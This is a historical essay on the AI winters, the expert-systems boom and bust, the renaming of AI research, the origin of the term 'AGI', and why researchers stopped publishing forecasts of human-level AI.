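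In his reply, Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill even though his own department was under attack, because he valued AI as a way to understand the mind and not as a subject in itself. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, also broadly agreed with Lighthill. Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for more money for computers. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on BBC television that summer, wrote that if one took the three categories seriously, most AI researchers lost "intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

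Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" and says that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. A later introduction to the volume by Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, although some research continued. A review meeting in 1982 led to new funding through the government's Alvey programme. But in a letter from November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines.

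### The law on ARPA money

In the United States, AI laboratories lost some of their freedom because of the Vietnam War. Members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and Congress passed a law barring the Pentagon from funding work without a direct connection to military needs. ARPA, which added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA, had to justify its grants in military terms and attached more conditions to them, while the NSF took on more of the country's basic research.

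Haigh dates the law to 1973, the year Lighthill's report came out. The Portal Wiki is a weaker source, but it identifies the law as the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of Public Law 91-121, and dates it to November 1969. The earlier date is more likely to be right, at least for the original rule, because the wiki's reference is so exact. If so, Congress acted more than three years before the Lighthill report, and the two events were separate.

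Either way, the rule covered every subject that the military paid for, so Congress was not punishing AI for its forecasts. The rule probably hurt AI more than most fields because AI had depended so heavily on an agency that funded research with little scrutiny.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Many accounts call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives the standard version: logic-based programs could not handle the richness of real problems, and a winter followed, marked by Lighthill's report, until expert systems revived the field. Some writers add that the report encouraged funders in other countries to ask harder questions.

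Haigh thinks no such general winter happened. He looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Over the next five years, which should have been the worst of the winter, membership grew about 23% a year, slightly faster than in the previous four, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

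These figures measure interest in the field rather than its funding. A student who joined SIGART counts as much as Minsky, and the total would not fall if ARPA cancelled a contract. Haigh accepts that the slowdown was worst at a few famous laboratories, and thinks the story took hold because people from those places gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs. About 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, where Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and one student of a student gave six of the nine invited papers.

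The field's prestige did not grow with its membership. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were AI researchers. After Newell and Simon shared the award in 1975, no AI researcher won it until 1994, while nine theoretical computer scientists won it in between. Researchers using theorists' methods also showed that many central problems in AI were NP-complete or worse, meaning that nobody knows a way to solve them that stays fast as the problems get bigger. These results gave mathematical support to Lighthill's complaint about the combinatorial explosion.

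The 1970s therefore look like a real winter in Britain and a period of tighter funding at the richest American laboratories, although the field grew overall. The timing suggests that funding cuts were not what stopped researchers from predicting human-level AI. Simon had made his forecasts by 1960 and Minsky by 1967, and both had stopped before Congress or Lighthill acted. Had the cuts come earlier, they might have been enough to discourage such predictions, because most of the people who had named dates worked in those American laboratories.

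### The expert-systems boom

When money returned on a large scale, researchers were promising programs that could each do one narrow job, rather than human-level AI. Edward Feigenbaum and his students at Stanford had decided that a program needed knowledge of its subject more than powerful general reasoning, and they built expert systems for chemists and doctors. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Feigenbaum's bold claim that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the decisions of a skilled professional.

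The best-known example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into instructions for building them. The first version had only 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, according to estimates that Senator cites, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in expert systems. Peter Hart, who had started working on them after ARPA's money for the Shakey project ran out, remembered that a new firm seemed to appear every week.

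Governments then put more money into the field. Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project, which included work on computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as an economic threat. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. Britain started a programme called Alvey, and Europe started one called ESPRIT.

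DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and justified it to Congress by its direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. The Mansfield Amendment may have encouraged this pitch. An agency that had to show military value could not easily ask for money to study how reasoning works, so it promised vehicles, whose success or failure anyone could see.

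Cyc, the most ambitious project of the decade, was much broader. Doug Lenat, who led it, wanted to write down everyday knowledge for a computer until it could learn the rest from books and newspapers. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. Even so, he was mostly estimating labour, not predicting when a machine would be as intelligent as a person.

### The bust

DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. The initiative's work on speech recognition had gone well, but other parts had disappointed. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also reduced the initiative. DARPA moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical work. Much of this matched a worst case that Drew McDermott of Yale had described at a 1984 panel called "The Dark Ages of AI".

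Companies were finding that expert systems cost a lot to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal systems and their rules. Customers had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but now had to hire AI specialists to maintain it. A shortage of these specialists had driven up their wages, and few customers could afford to keep paying them for long.

The programs also had serious technical faults. Senator describes them as brittle, meaning that they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, and notes that they lacked common sense, handled uncertainty badly and could not learn when circumstances changed. Even a good program might save little time. One that diagnosed well, for instance, did only a small part of a doctor's job.

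Several firms had sold "shells", expert systems without any rules in them. Customers who bought a shell still had to collect the knowledge, which was the main cost of an expert system. Other firms made special workstations for Lisp, the language of most AI research, but general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had far more customers and soon overtook them. Senator points out that none of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today, though some outlasted the bust. Other firms bought the Carnegie Group and Inference in 1998 and 1999, and Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010.

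### How far the field fell

Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Research grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs.

Mentions in print followed a similar course. In the late 1980s the phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence", and in the 1990s both became much rarer. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining.

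Haigh also cites the Turing Awards as evidence that AI lost standing, because none went to AI for sixteen years, from 1995 to 2010. But prize committees reward work long after it is done, so their choices are weak evidence of what people thought of AI at the time. An even longer gap, of eighteen years between 1975 and 1994, included the whole expert-systems boom. The award that ended that gap went to Feigenbaum, the "father of expert systems", and Raj Reddy, a specialist in speech recognition, after the market for expert systems had collapsed.

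Universities changed much less than the market did. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society listed AI and robotics as one of the ten areas every computer science student should study, although they gave it only nine lecture hours. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

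Rule-based software also stayed in use, often under other names. Businesses used it for their "business logic", engineers used it in network security, and Oracle built it into its databases. By Senator's count, a conference for AI applications in actual use published 30 papers in 1989 and still published 16 to 18 a year from 1993 to 1996, so organisations were putting AI programs to work even during the supposed winter.

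### From narrow products to general AI

The products that failed in the 1980s each did one kind of job, but companies had sold them as AI, so their failure also discredited research that had little to do with them. According to Senator, funders in the late 1980s and early 1990s tended to prefer specific applications, such as image understanding or planning, to more general approaches. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," and described a retreat into specialised subproblems.

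This reaction made some sense. The main textbooks of the period covered only symbolic AI, so most people in computing knew of no other route to a thinking machine. Expert systems were symbolic AI's great commercial success. If hand-written rules could not keep up with one company's computer orders, people could reasonably doubt that such rules would ever capture everything an adult knows. But this doubt applied only to hand-written rules, not to neural networks, which learn from examples. Neural-network researchers mostly worked outside mainstream AI, and Haigh thinks the stigma of the winter was one reason they long preferred other names for their work.

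Researchers had themselves encouraged people to connect narrow programs with general intelligence. Drawing on Agar's work on Lighthill, Haigh argues that AI researchers blurred the two to turn small achievements into large promises, which left them open to anyone who attacked the connection. Blurring them also made it easy to see a failed product as a failure of the whole idea.

### How much was overpromising to blame?

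Senator's first lesson from the expert-systems bust is that researchers should be careful about their claims, because excitement outweighed careful analysis and an AI winter followed. But most of the causes he lists would have applied even if researchers had claimed less. The programs could not learn and were expensive to maintain, and cheaper computers made the special hardware obsolete.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became commercial products at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that others thought impractical. Laboratories built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software. Work on both technologies later won Turing Awards. But relational databases became standard equipment for large companies, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.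 Haigh has noted elsewhere that people also made over-optimistic predictions about computer graphics and scientific computing, and that the results eventually surpassed those predictions.

Hype alone does not seem to cause busts, since some of these fields were hyped too and did not have one. Expert systems lacked a product that ordinary customers could run without a team of specialists. The comparison with databases is limited, because it involves only two technologies and database companies did not claim to replace doctors. Bigger promises are harder to keep, and they also made the loss of funding larger. If Feigenbaum and others had claimed less for expert systems, companies and governments would have invested less in them and had less to withdraw.

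Forecasts of human-level AI contributed very little to the bust of the late 1980s, because AI researchers had published hardly any since 1970. Lighthill had criticized the field for such forecasts in 1973, though the council that hired him had other reasons to be unhappy. In the 1980s, researchers got into trouble for promises that a customer could check within a few years.

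## How researchers changed what they said and what they called their work

AI researchers began warning each other about careless claims more than ten years before the market for expert systems collapsed. Most of these warnings were about how people described existing programs, and hardly any were about when human-level AI would arrive. Meanwhile, some of the people who had once predicted dates for it began giving answers too vague to check, and many of their colleagues stopped calling their work AI. A minority kept human-level AI as their goal, and in the 2000s some of them gave it a new name.

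### Programs called UNDERSTAND

In April 1976 the newsletter of SIGART, the special interest group whose membership Haigh counted, published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a funny attack on AI by Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher. McDermott (1976) placed the field on "the border of respectability", and therefore on the border of crackpottery. Many critics thought it had already crossed that border, and he wrote that researchers had answered them by wrapping themselves in "the cloak of Science". In private, he wrote, they were proud of exploring weird ideas. He thought they were right to be, because he saw no other way to make progress.

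One of McDermott's complaints was about the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. A name doesn't change how a program runs, but people draw conclusions from it. If a researcher calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, others will assume that the program understands something, and the researcher may come to believe it too. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

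Paine (2009) summarises two more complaints in a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Some researchers believed their problems would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in ordinary language. Others took credit for programs that did not exist. They wrote version one, identified its shortcomings, and then behaved as if identifying them were the same as writing version two. This discouraged further research, presumably because other researchers thought somebody had already done the work.

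These complaints also undermine the early forecasts. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon extrapolated from the programs they had. If a program's name exaggerates its abilities, or its second version exists only on paper, the extrapolation starts too high and gives too early a date. McDermott's paper cannot have caused the founders' silence, though, because Simon, Minsky and Good had made their last known forecasts by 1970. The attack was also fairly friendly. At the end McDermott called most AI workers responsible people, though he added that it was "beyond the scope of this paper" to say anything good about anyone. He also admitted to the same faults himself.

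The habit continued after the paper came out. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of an IBM executive who said the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Mitchell sees the same problem in the names of tests. Researchers name a test after a broad skill such as language understanding, a program outscores people on it, and journalists report that machines now understand language better than people do.

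### The 1984 panel

Eight years later McDermott chaired a discussion at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and the transcript was published the next year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The expert-systems boom was at full strength, but he said that anyone who had been in the field for more than about four years was deeply uneasy. He described a worst case in which DARPA's programme and Japan's Fifth Generation fail, the start-ups close, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

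McDermott said that some people already called this scenario an "AI winter". Mitchell quotes the passage as a warning but leaves out McDermott's next remark, that he thought neither this scenario nor a milder one very likely. McDermott wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, a colleague of McDermott's at Yale who worked on programs that understand language, then described a forecast of his own. Around 1974 another researcher, Eugene Charniak, had kept telling him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the panel. "I haven't done them." He now thought that fifty years might not be enough. He didn't say what he had promised, so this may not have been a forecast of human-level AI. But a well-known researcher had named a ten-year date in conversation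 at a time when the founders had stopped doing so in print.

Balakrishnan Chandrasekaran of Ohio State had heard bigger claims than that. He said that even five years earlier, AI people used to talk about how they would clone the human mind, and that it had scared him. If he remembered correctly, such talk was still common around 1979, when very few forecasts were published. Researchers may therefore have kept saying such things well after they stopped writing them down.

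Despite his own failure, Schank complained that expectations for the field had become too low. He said that researchers gave slick talks as if they had solved everything, and had forgotten that they were there to do science. He reminded them that AI meant making machines intelligent, and he called the companies' products "derivatives" of it. He had recently met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system firms. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to put everything a person knows into a computer, the developer replied that expert systems did this.

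Two of the panelists doubted that disappointment would do the field much harm. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, known for the program that DEC called XCON, said that his customers were cautious and that he was often the one proposing something grander. He thought they would get less than they had hoped for, but would still get something useful and end up better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA had seen almost every computing project at one Navy command run into trouble, yet the government kept buying because enough of them succeeded. Both were too optimistic about the money, which DARPA began moving elsewhere within a few years. But John McDermott may have been right about the customers, because the cost of maintaining expert systems would have driven many of them away even if they had never expected a machine that thinks.

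Towards the end, somebody from one of America's fifty largest companies stood up to reassure the academics. The company's four-person AI group was "not claiming to do AI". It had begun to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems", and was trying to drop the term "AI". The speaker called this expectation management. Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company just said it had some smart programmers working on hard problems.

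The renaming that Drew McDermott had included in his worst-case scenario was already under way at the height of the boom, in a company that was happy with the technology. People were avoiding the name before any collapse because they thought it would lead others to expect more than they could deliver.

### Answers that commit to nothing

John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is the best-known example of an unusable forecast. It could be proved wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1982 or had still not arrived by 2477.

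Conceptual breakthroughs follow no trend line, so anyone who thinks AI depends on them should give a wide range, as McCarthy did. Armstrong's midpoint misrepresents McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, which should be read in multiples. Fifty years is ten times five and a tenth of 500, so the middle of the range is fifty years, or 2027. McCarthy may never have thought of his range this way, but fifty years was also the median answer his colleagues gave in the 1972 poll.

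Licklider had given a range nearly as wide in 1960, when the field was four years old, so researchers did not invent such ranges to cover for failed predictions. The change was that former optimists started to sound like him. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* sets Minsky's 1967 forecast beside his 1982 admission that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". The later statement is about difficulty and gives no date that anyone could hold him to.

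Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had directed the work on Shakey, was almost as careful. Some fifty years after the field began, he wrote in *Routes to the Summit* that reaching human-level AI "might even take another fifty years or longer". Because he wrote "might" and "or longer", he committed himself to neither an earliest nor a latest date.

A researcher who gave such an answer may have honestly been unable to narrow the range, or may have privately expected AI in, say, thirty years and said "five to 500" to protect himself. McCarthy's and Nilsson's published statements don't show which was true of them.

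### New names for the work

Researchers have chosen names for tactical reasons since the field began. According to an anniversary newsletter in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, an older science of control and feedback in animals and machines.

Business software provides the clearest case of people keeping the work but changing its name. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that companies in the 1990s sold the basic idea of expert systems as "business logic", part of a push to spread programs over many connected computers. Some in-house AI groups also carried on under other names once they could no longer get resources by calling their work AI. Individuals made similar adjustments. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial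 intelligence" on job applications.

Unlike these examples, machine learning, pattern recognition and intelligent agents were mostly not AI under another name. Many of the people who used those terms had different methods and training, and some had never called their work AI.

IBM's work on speech recognition is a good test because other researchers were working on the same problem under the other name. In the 1970s, ARPA treated the speech projects it funded as AI, but IBM's speech group, run by Fred Jelinek, did not think of its work as AI. AI researchers usually thought a program needed a great deal of knowledge to make sense of language. To parse "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" differently, for instance, it would have to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

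Jelinek's group instead used a statistical model, which estimated how likely each word was to follow another and used these probabilities to guess what the speaker had said. To train it, IBM collected English text wherever it could, including 100 million words of legal documents from its defence against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group had started with different ideas and was not hiding from a bad reputation. IBM paid for the work because it hoped to sell more mainframes.

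Pattern recognition also had a separate history. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh draws on, found that many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s already identified with pattern recognition or machine learning. Much of this research was done in engineering schools. Both names were decades old when the expert-systems market collapsed, so they cannot have been a response to it.

Symbolic AI had no place for the methods of neural network researchers, who started their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, in 1987. It eventually grew much larger than AAAI's. They would have had good reason to go elsewhere even if AI's reputation had been excellent. But the separation persisted in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and few accepted. By then AI itself had changed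 a great deal, which supports Haigh's view that stigma, as well as the difference in methods, had kept them away.

The term "intelligent agents" fits worst with the theory that researchers renamed their work to avoid calling it AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made the agent the "unifying theme" of their 1995 textbook, but they titled the book *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and it became the standard text around the world. In their sense, an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings, so even a thermostat counts as a very simple one. The idea connected AI with economics and operations research, which also study how to make good choices with incomplete information.

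Methods and communities therefore explain much of the vocabulary of the 1990s. They don't explain why so many people later took the old name back. IBM branded Watson as artificial intelligence when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, even though it worked by finding phrases statistically similar to the question, an approach much closer to Jelinek's than to symbolic AI. Neural networks went from "machine learning" to "AI" in the years after 2012 without becoming a different technology. If names simply followed methods, both would have kept their own. The word seems to have come back when it became an advantage again, which suggests that its bad reputation had helped to keep it away. (In Mitchell's view "machine learning" is itself a wishful mnemonic, since a person who has learned something can use it in new situations, and programs often can't.)

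### The loss of the general goal

The new names mattered for forecasting because they described smaller goals. People were less likely to ask an expert in pattern recognition when machines would be as intelligent as humans. According to American Heritage, researchers had started to narrow their aims in the 1970s, when no program could follow a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old. Some worked only on vision, while others worked on robots that could move responsively or on expert systems.

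Rodney Brooks remarked in a 1991 paper that nobody talked any more about replicating the whole of human intelligence, so the retreat he described had happened by then at the latest. The remark is easy to misdate because Haigh, who cites the 1991 paper, quotes it just after mentioning that Brooks took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. "Nobody" was an exaggeration, since Hans Moravec was still publishing forecasts and Doug Lenat was still entering everyday knowledge into Cyc.

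Brooks planned to start with robots that could move around as well as insects. By 2005, Spinney reported in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, Brooks's goals were the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and a toddler's ability to recognise objects. These are human standards, but they are specific enough for an engineer to work on and modest enough to avoid ridicule.

Others missed the old ambition. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *American Scientist*, quotes a complaint that the field had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains", and adds that at a mathematics meeting Minsky lamented the neglect of the field's deepest long-range goals.

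### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nilsson published an article in *AI Magazine* called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He argued that if researchers achieved human-level AI, machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. To reach that goal, he wanted researchers to build one general system with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and then teach it any of the thousands of jobs that people do, rather than build a separate system for each job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote the central passage in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

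Nilsson called this the "employment test" in a lecture for Stanford students. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) illustrates it with jobs from an official-looking list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard, and marriage and family counsellor. A roofer's helper needs good balance and a counsellor needs to understand people. AI was poor at both, which counts against the view that playing chess or proving theorems is most of the way to intelligence.

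Nilsson's test is close to what Simon had predicted in 1960, but it covers "most" paid tasks rather than "any" work, and it has no deadline. It let Nilsson discuss human-level AI seriously without forecasting it, and it gave later forecasters something fairly definite to predict.

In his lecture, Nilsson listed more than twenty technical tools that AI had produced and the fields that used them, from genomics to business, then said that little work was being done toward human-level AI. He had explained this in *Routes to the Summit* with a story about mountaineers. Some had given up on the summit because they thought it nobler to help people along the route. Others had developed such useful climbing gear that they wandered off into "green valleys" to use it on problems in biology, business and defence. On this account, at least some researchers dropped the general goal because the narrow work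 was going well, not because they feared looking foolish.

The lecture ended with a chart that Nilsson called "Peter Hart's question", which plotted AI's progress over time as a person's age. It showed AI as a middle-aged diagnostician around 1970 and a young hot-rod driver by 2005, the year a robot Volkswagen drove itself 132 miles across a desert. The next stage was a ten-year-old child, with two question marks for its date.

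Like Nilsson, Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, was open about pursuing human-level AI in 2005. That March, as Kassan recounts in a sceptical article for *Skeptic*, newspapers across the United States reported that Hawkins had founded a company to reach it through neuroscience. Kassan thought the goal was still far off, but Hawkins was already wealthy and respected, so he could announce it with little risk to his income or reputation.

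### Where "AGI" came from

"AI" had come to mean mostly narrow systems, so the people who still wanted to build general intelligence needed a new term for what "AI" had originally meant.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about AI and nanotechnology. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints his definition.

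He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people seem to have noticed the phrase at the time.

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on through a book. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, says he launched it as the title of a collection of research papers, which he dates to 2005, after discussions with contributors including Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Shane Legg. They learned only later that Gubrud had used it first. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) says Legg suggested the word "general" to Goertzel in 2001, and the term then spread through online forums. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Voss together and gives the year as 2002. These accounts are compatible if the group settled on the title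 in 2001 or 2002 and the book took a few years to appear.

Goertzel liked the term partly because it recalled "general intelligence" in psychology, the common factor that IQ tests try to measure. A series of AGI conferences, which he dates from 2006, gradually made the term familiar to other AI researchers. In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to AGI. Adams and colleagues, who wrote up the results, adopted Nilsson's goal of a teachable system that could do people's jobs. They ordered their milestones by the stages of human development from birth to adulthood, much as Brooks had measured his robots against children.

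Most people in this community assumed that building general intelligence is a different kind of task from building narrow AI. Goertzel calls this the "core AGI hypothesis". Dreyfus had long made a similar point against the early optimists, and his brother Stuart compared their claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. If general intelligence needs different methods, then steady progress in chess, speech or image recognition is little help in predicting when it will arrive. Yet in Armstrong's data, the AGI researchers were the group most likely to predict that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away.

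The new term did not make clear what people were forecasting. Goertzel himself says that it has no widely accepted precise definition, and he compares it to "life", which biologists study without agreeing on a definition. Some researchers mean human-level performance across many tasks, while others mean the ability to learn new skills or to reach goals in many environments. OpenAI, like Nilsson, defines it in terms of work, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes a report that OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a financial threshold, with AGI reached only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

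## Why silence was the safer choice for a researcher

When a researcher publishes a date for human-level AI, colleagues judge it within weeks, but it takes decades to find out whether the date was right. By then the researcher may well have retired or died. There are no good measurements of how much such a forecast harms or benefits its author, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how a sensible person could have an opinion worth hearing and still keep it private.

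### An illustration

Suppose a researcher could publish a 20-year forecast that has a 30% chance of being right. The researcher would gain 10 points of reputation for being right and lose 5 for being wrong, which averages 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. But the result arrives in 20 years, and most people care less about distant gains and losses than about immediate ones. If the researcher discounts the future at 5% a year, a point in 20 years is worth about 0.38 of a point today, so the −0.5 shrinks to about −0.2. Colleagues who dislike such forecasts would also think a little less of the researcher straight away, a loss of 1 point. The total is about −1.2, so the researcher does better by saying nothing.

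Now suppose another author has the same forecast and the same 30% chance, but gains 1 from the attention. The total is about +0.8, so this author publishes. The two authors differ only in how their audiences react this week, and that difference is about ten times as large as the discounted value of the forecast.

The forecast is worth (10p − 5(1 − p)) / 1.05^T + r, where p is the chance of being right, T is the wait in years and r is the immediate reaction. With a 20-year wait, the researcher should make the forecast only if p is above 51%, while the author who enjoys attention should make it if p is above 16%. With a 50-year wait, the author who enjoys attention gains even if the forecast is certain to be wrong.

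The penalty for being wrong is the least certain of these numbers. Herbert Simon's chess prediction had failed by 1967, yet he shared the Turing Award in 1975 and won a Nobel Prize in 1978. If being wrong carries no penalty, the researcher's total rises to about +0.1, even with colleagues' disapproval included. Famous founders therefore had little personal reason to stop, and Simon and Minsky more likely stopped because they had changed their minds than because they feared the consequences. A graduate student who needed those colleagues for jobs and references was in a weaker position. The incentives therefore explain why hardly anybody took the founders' place better than they explain why the founders stopped.

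### Who spoke anyway

If this is roughly how people chose, the public forecasts came from an unusual group. Many of the people who named dates for human-level AI in the 1990s were futurists who knew one another from mailing lists, where such predictions were more welcome than they would have been in an AI department.

A researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away had little to gain from saying so publicly. The forecast would sell few books, and colleagues who already agreed would not be impressed. Published forecasts should therefore be earlier than the typical researcher's private guess, even if everyone who publishes is sincere. This fits the 1972 poll, whose median answer of fifty years was longer than the wait in any pre-1980 forecast in AI Impacts' collection.

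A researcher risks less by answering an interviewer's question than by volunteering a prediction. The AI researchers whom Alexander Kruel interviewed typically gave later dates for human-level AI than those who had made public statements. One would expect this difference if interviews bring in people who would otherwise have kept quiet, though Kruel chose whom to ask, and those he asked could decline.

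### One laboratory's grant and everybody's reputation

In 1982, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, spoke to *Fortune* for an article on whether the field was near a breakthrough. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that when money for AI was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston worried that the new fad would raise "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

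Hans Moravec remembered the early 1970s in nearly the same words. An essay in Technology's Stories on promises in the history of AI quotes him as saying that many researchers were caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" after making much too optimistic promises to ARPA. Both men spoke with hindsight, and Moravec made bold forecasts himself, but they were describing their own field and had no obvious reason to make it look worse.

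Another invented example shows how competition could keep researchers exaggerating. Ten laboratories compete for money. An exaggerated proposal gains its laboratory 10 but does 20 of harm to the field in lost trust, which the ten laboratories share equally. If only one laboratory exaggerates, it gains 10 and loses 2. If all ten do, each gains 10 and loses 20. Each laboratory still does better by continuing, even though all ten would be better off if everybody stopped.

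Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect the people who make and hear them. A promise attracts money and allies, but the people who made it then have to live up to it. An applicant who promised a great deal and delivered less cannot easily promise less in the next proposal, particularly when a rival is promising more.

Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missile guidance suggests one reason why outsiders sounded so sure. He described a "certainty trough", in which people who are committed to a technology but don't build it are often less uncertain about it than the builders, who know what goes wrong. This fits the futurists of the 1990s but fits the 1950s poorly, since Simon and Minsky were builders and were more confident than almost anybody.

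If overclaiming harmed only the field's shared reputation, researchers would exaggerate more. They keep quiet only if someone penalizes them individually, and in AI the penalty came mostly from other researchers. Eugene Charniak repeatedly told Roger Schank that he was promising too much. According to Daniel Crevier's history, some of the older researchers warned their younger colleagues against overclaiming when money returned in the early 1980s. The researcher's 1-point loss from disapproval in the illustration can be read as the field's attempt to protect its reputation by penalizing people who put it at risk.

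### Why product claims survived

By the late 1970s, predicting a date for human-level AI brought in hardly any money, so disapproval was enough to discourage researchers from doing it. ARPA had to justify its grants by their military uses, and a company that wanted help with its computer orders didn't need human-level AI. A claim about a product, however, could win a contract. If a two-year product claim has the same odds and rewards as the forecast above, plus a contract worth 5 on signing, the total is about +4.5, which is enough to outweigh mild disapproval.

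A product could also partly succeed. A program that handled most orders correctly was worth having even if its makers had promised it would handle all of them, and John McDermott expected his customers to be content with something similar. But a researcher who predicted human-level AI by 1990 would get very little credit if the field had produced only a good chess program by then.

The excitement of the 1980s produced large claims about narrow systems. In 1984 *Fortune* described hopes for a diagnostic system that would pool the knowledge of several medical specialists and outdo any doctor, and judged such systems "years and years away". Minsky and Schank, who had both made rash predictions themselves, now objected to other people's. They told the magazine that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

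A researcher could still talk about human-level AI at very little risk by saying it was centuries away. Only an early arrival could prove this wrong, and until then every year without human-level AI would seem to support it. Colleagues would think the claim modest, and funders would be reassured that nobody was about to waste their money. Pessimism had been less comfortable for Dreyfus in 1965, because the leaders of the field were optimists and he was attacking their methods. After 1973 a pessimist was mostly agreeing with them. Some risk remained, especially for younger researchers in later years. Someone who said "not for centuries" at the age of 30 in 2010 may have to explain it, although someone who said it at 60 in 1980 was probably safe.

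### Shane Legg's recollections

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given the best-known account of how the field treated researchers who took human-level AI seriously. In podcast excerpts collected as *DeepMind* (2022), he says that ten to twelve years earlier "the whole notion of AGI was lunatic fringe" and people in the field would "roll their eyes and just walk away". He says this happened to him several times, and that some of those people later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

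Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had read a book by Ray Kurzweil and settled on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. According to Legg, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both thought he was "pretty crazy" to believe it. In job interviews at DeepMind, he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how applicants reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

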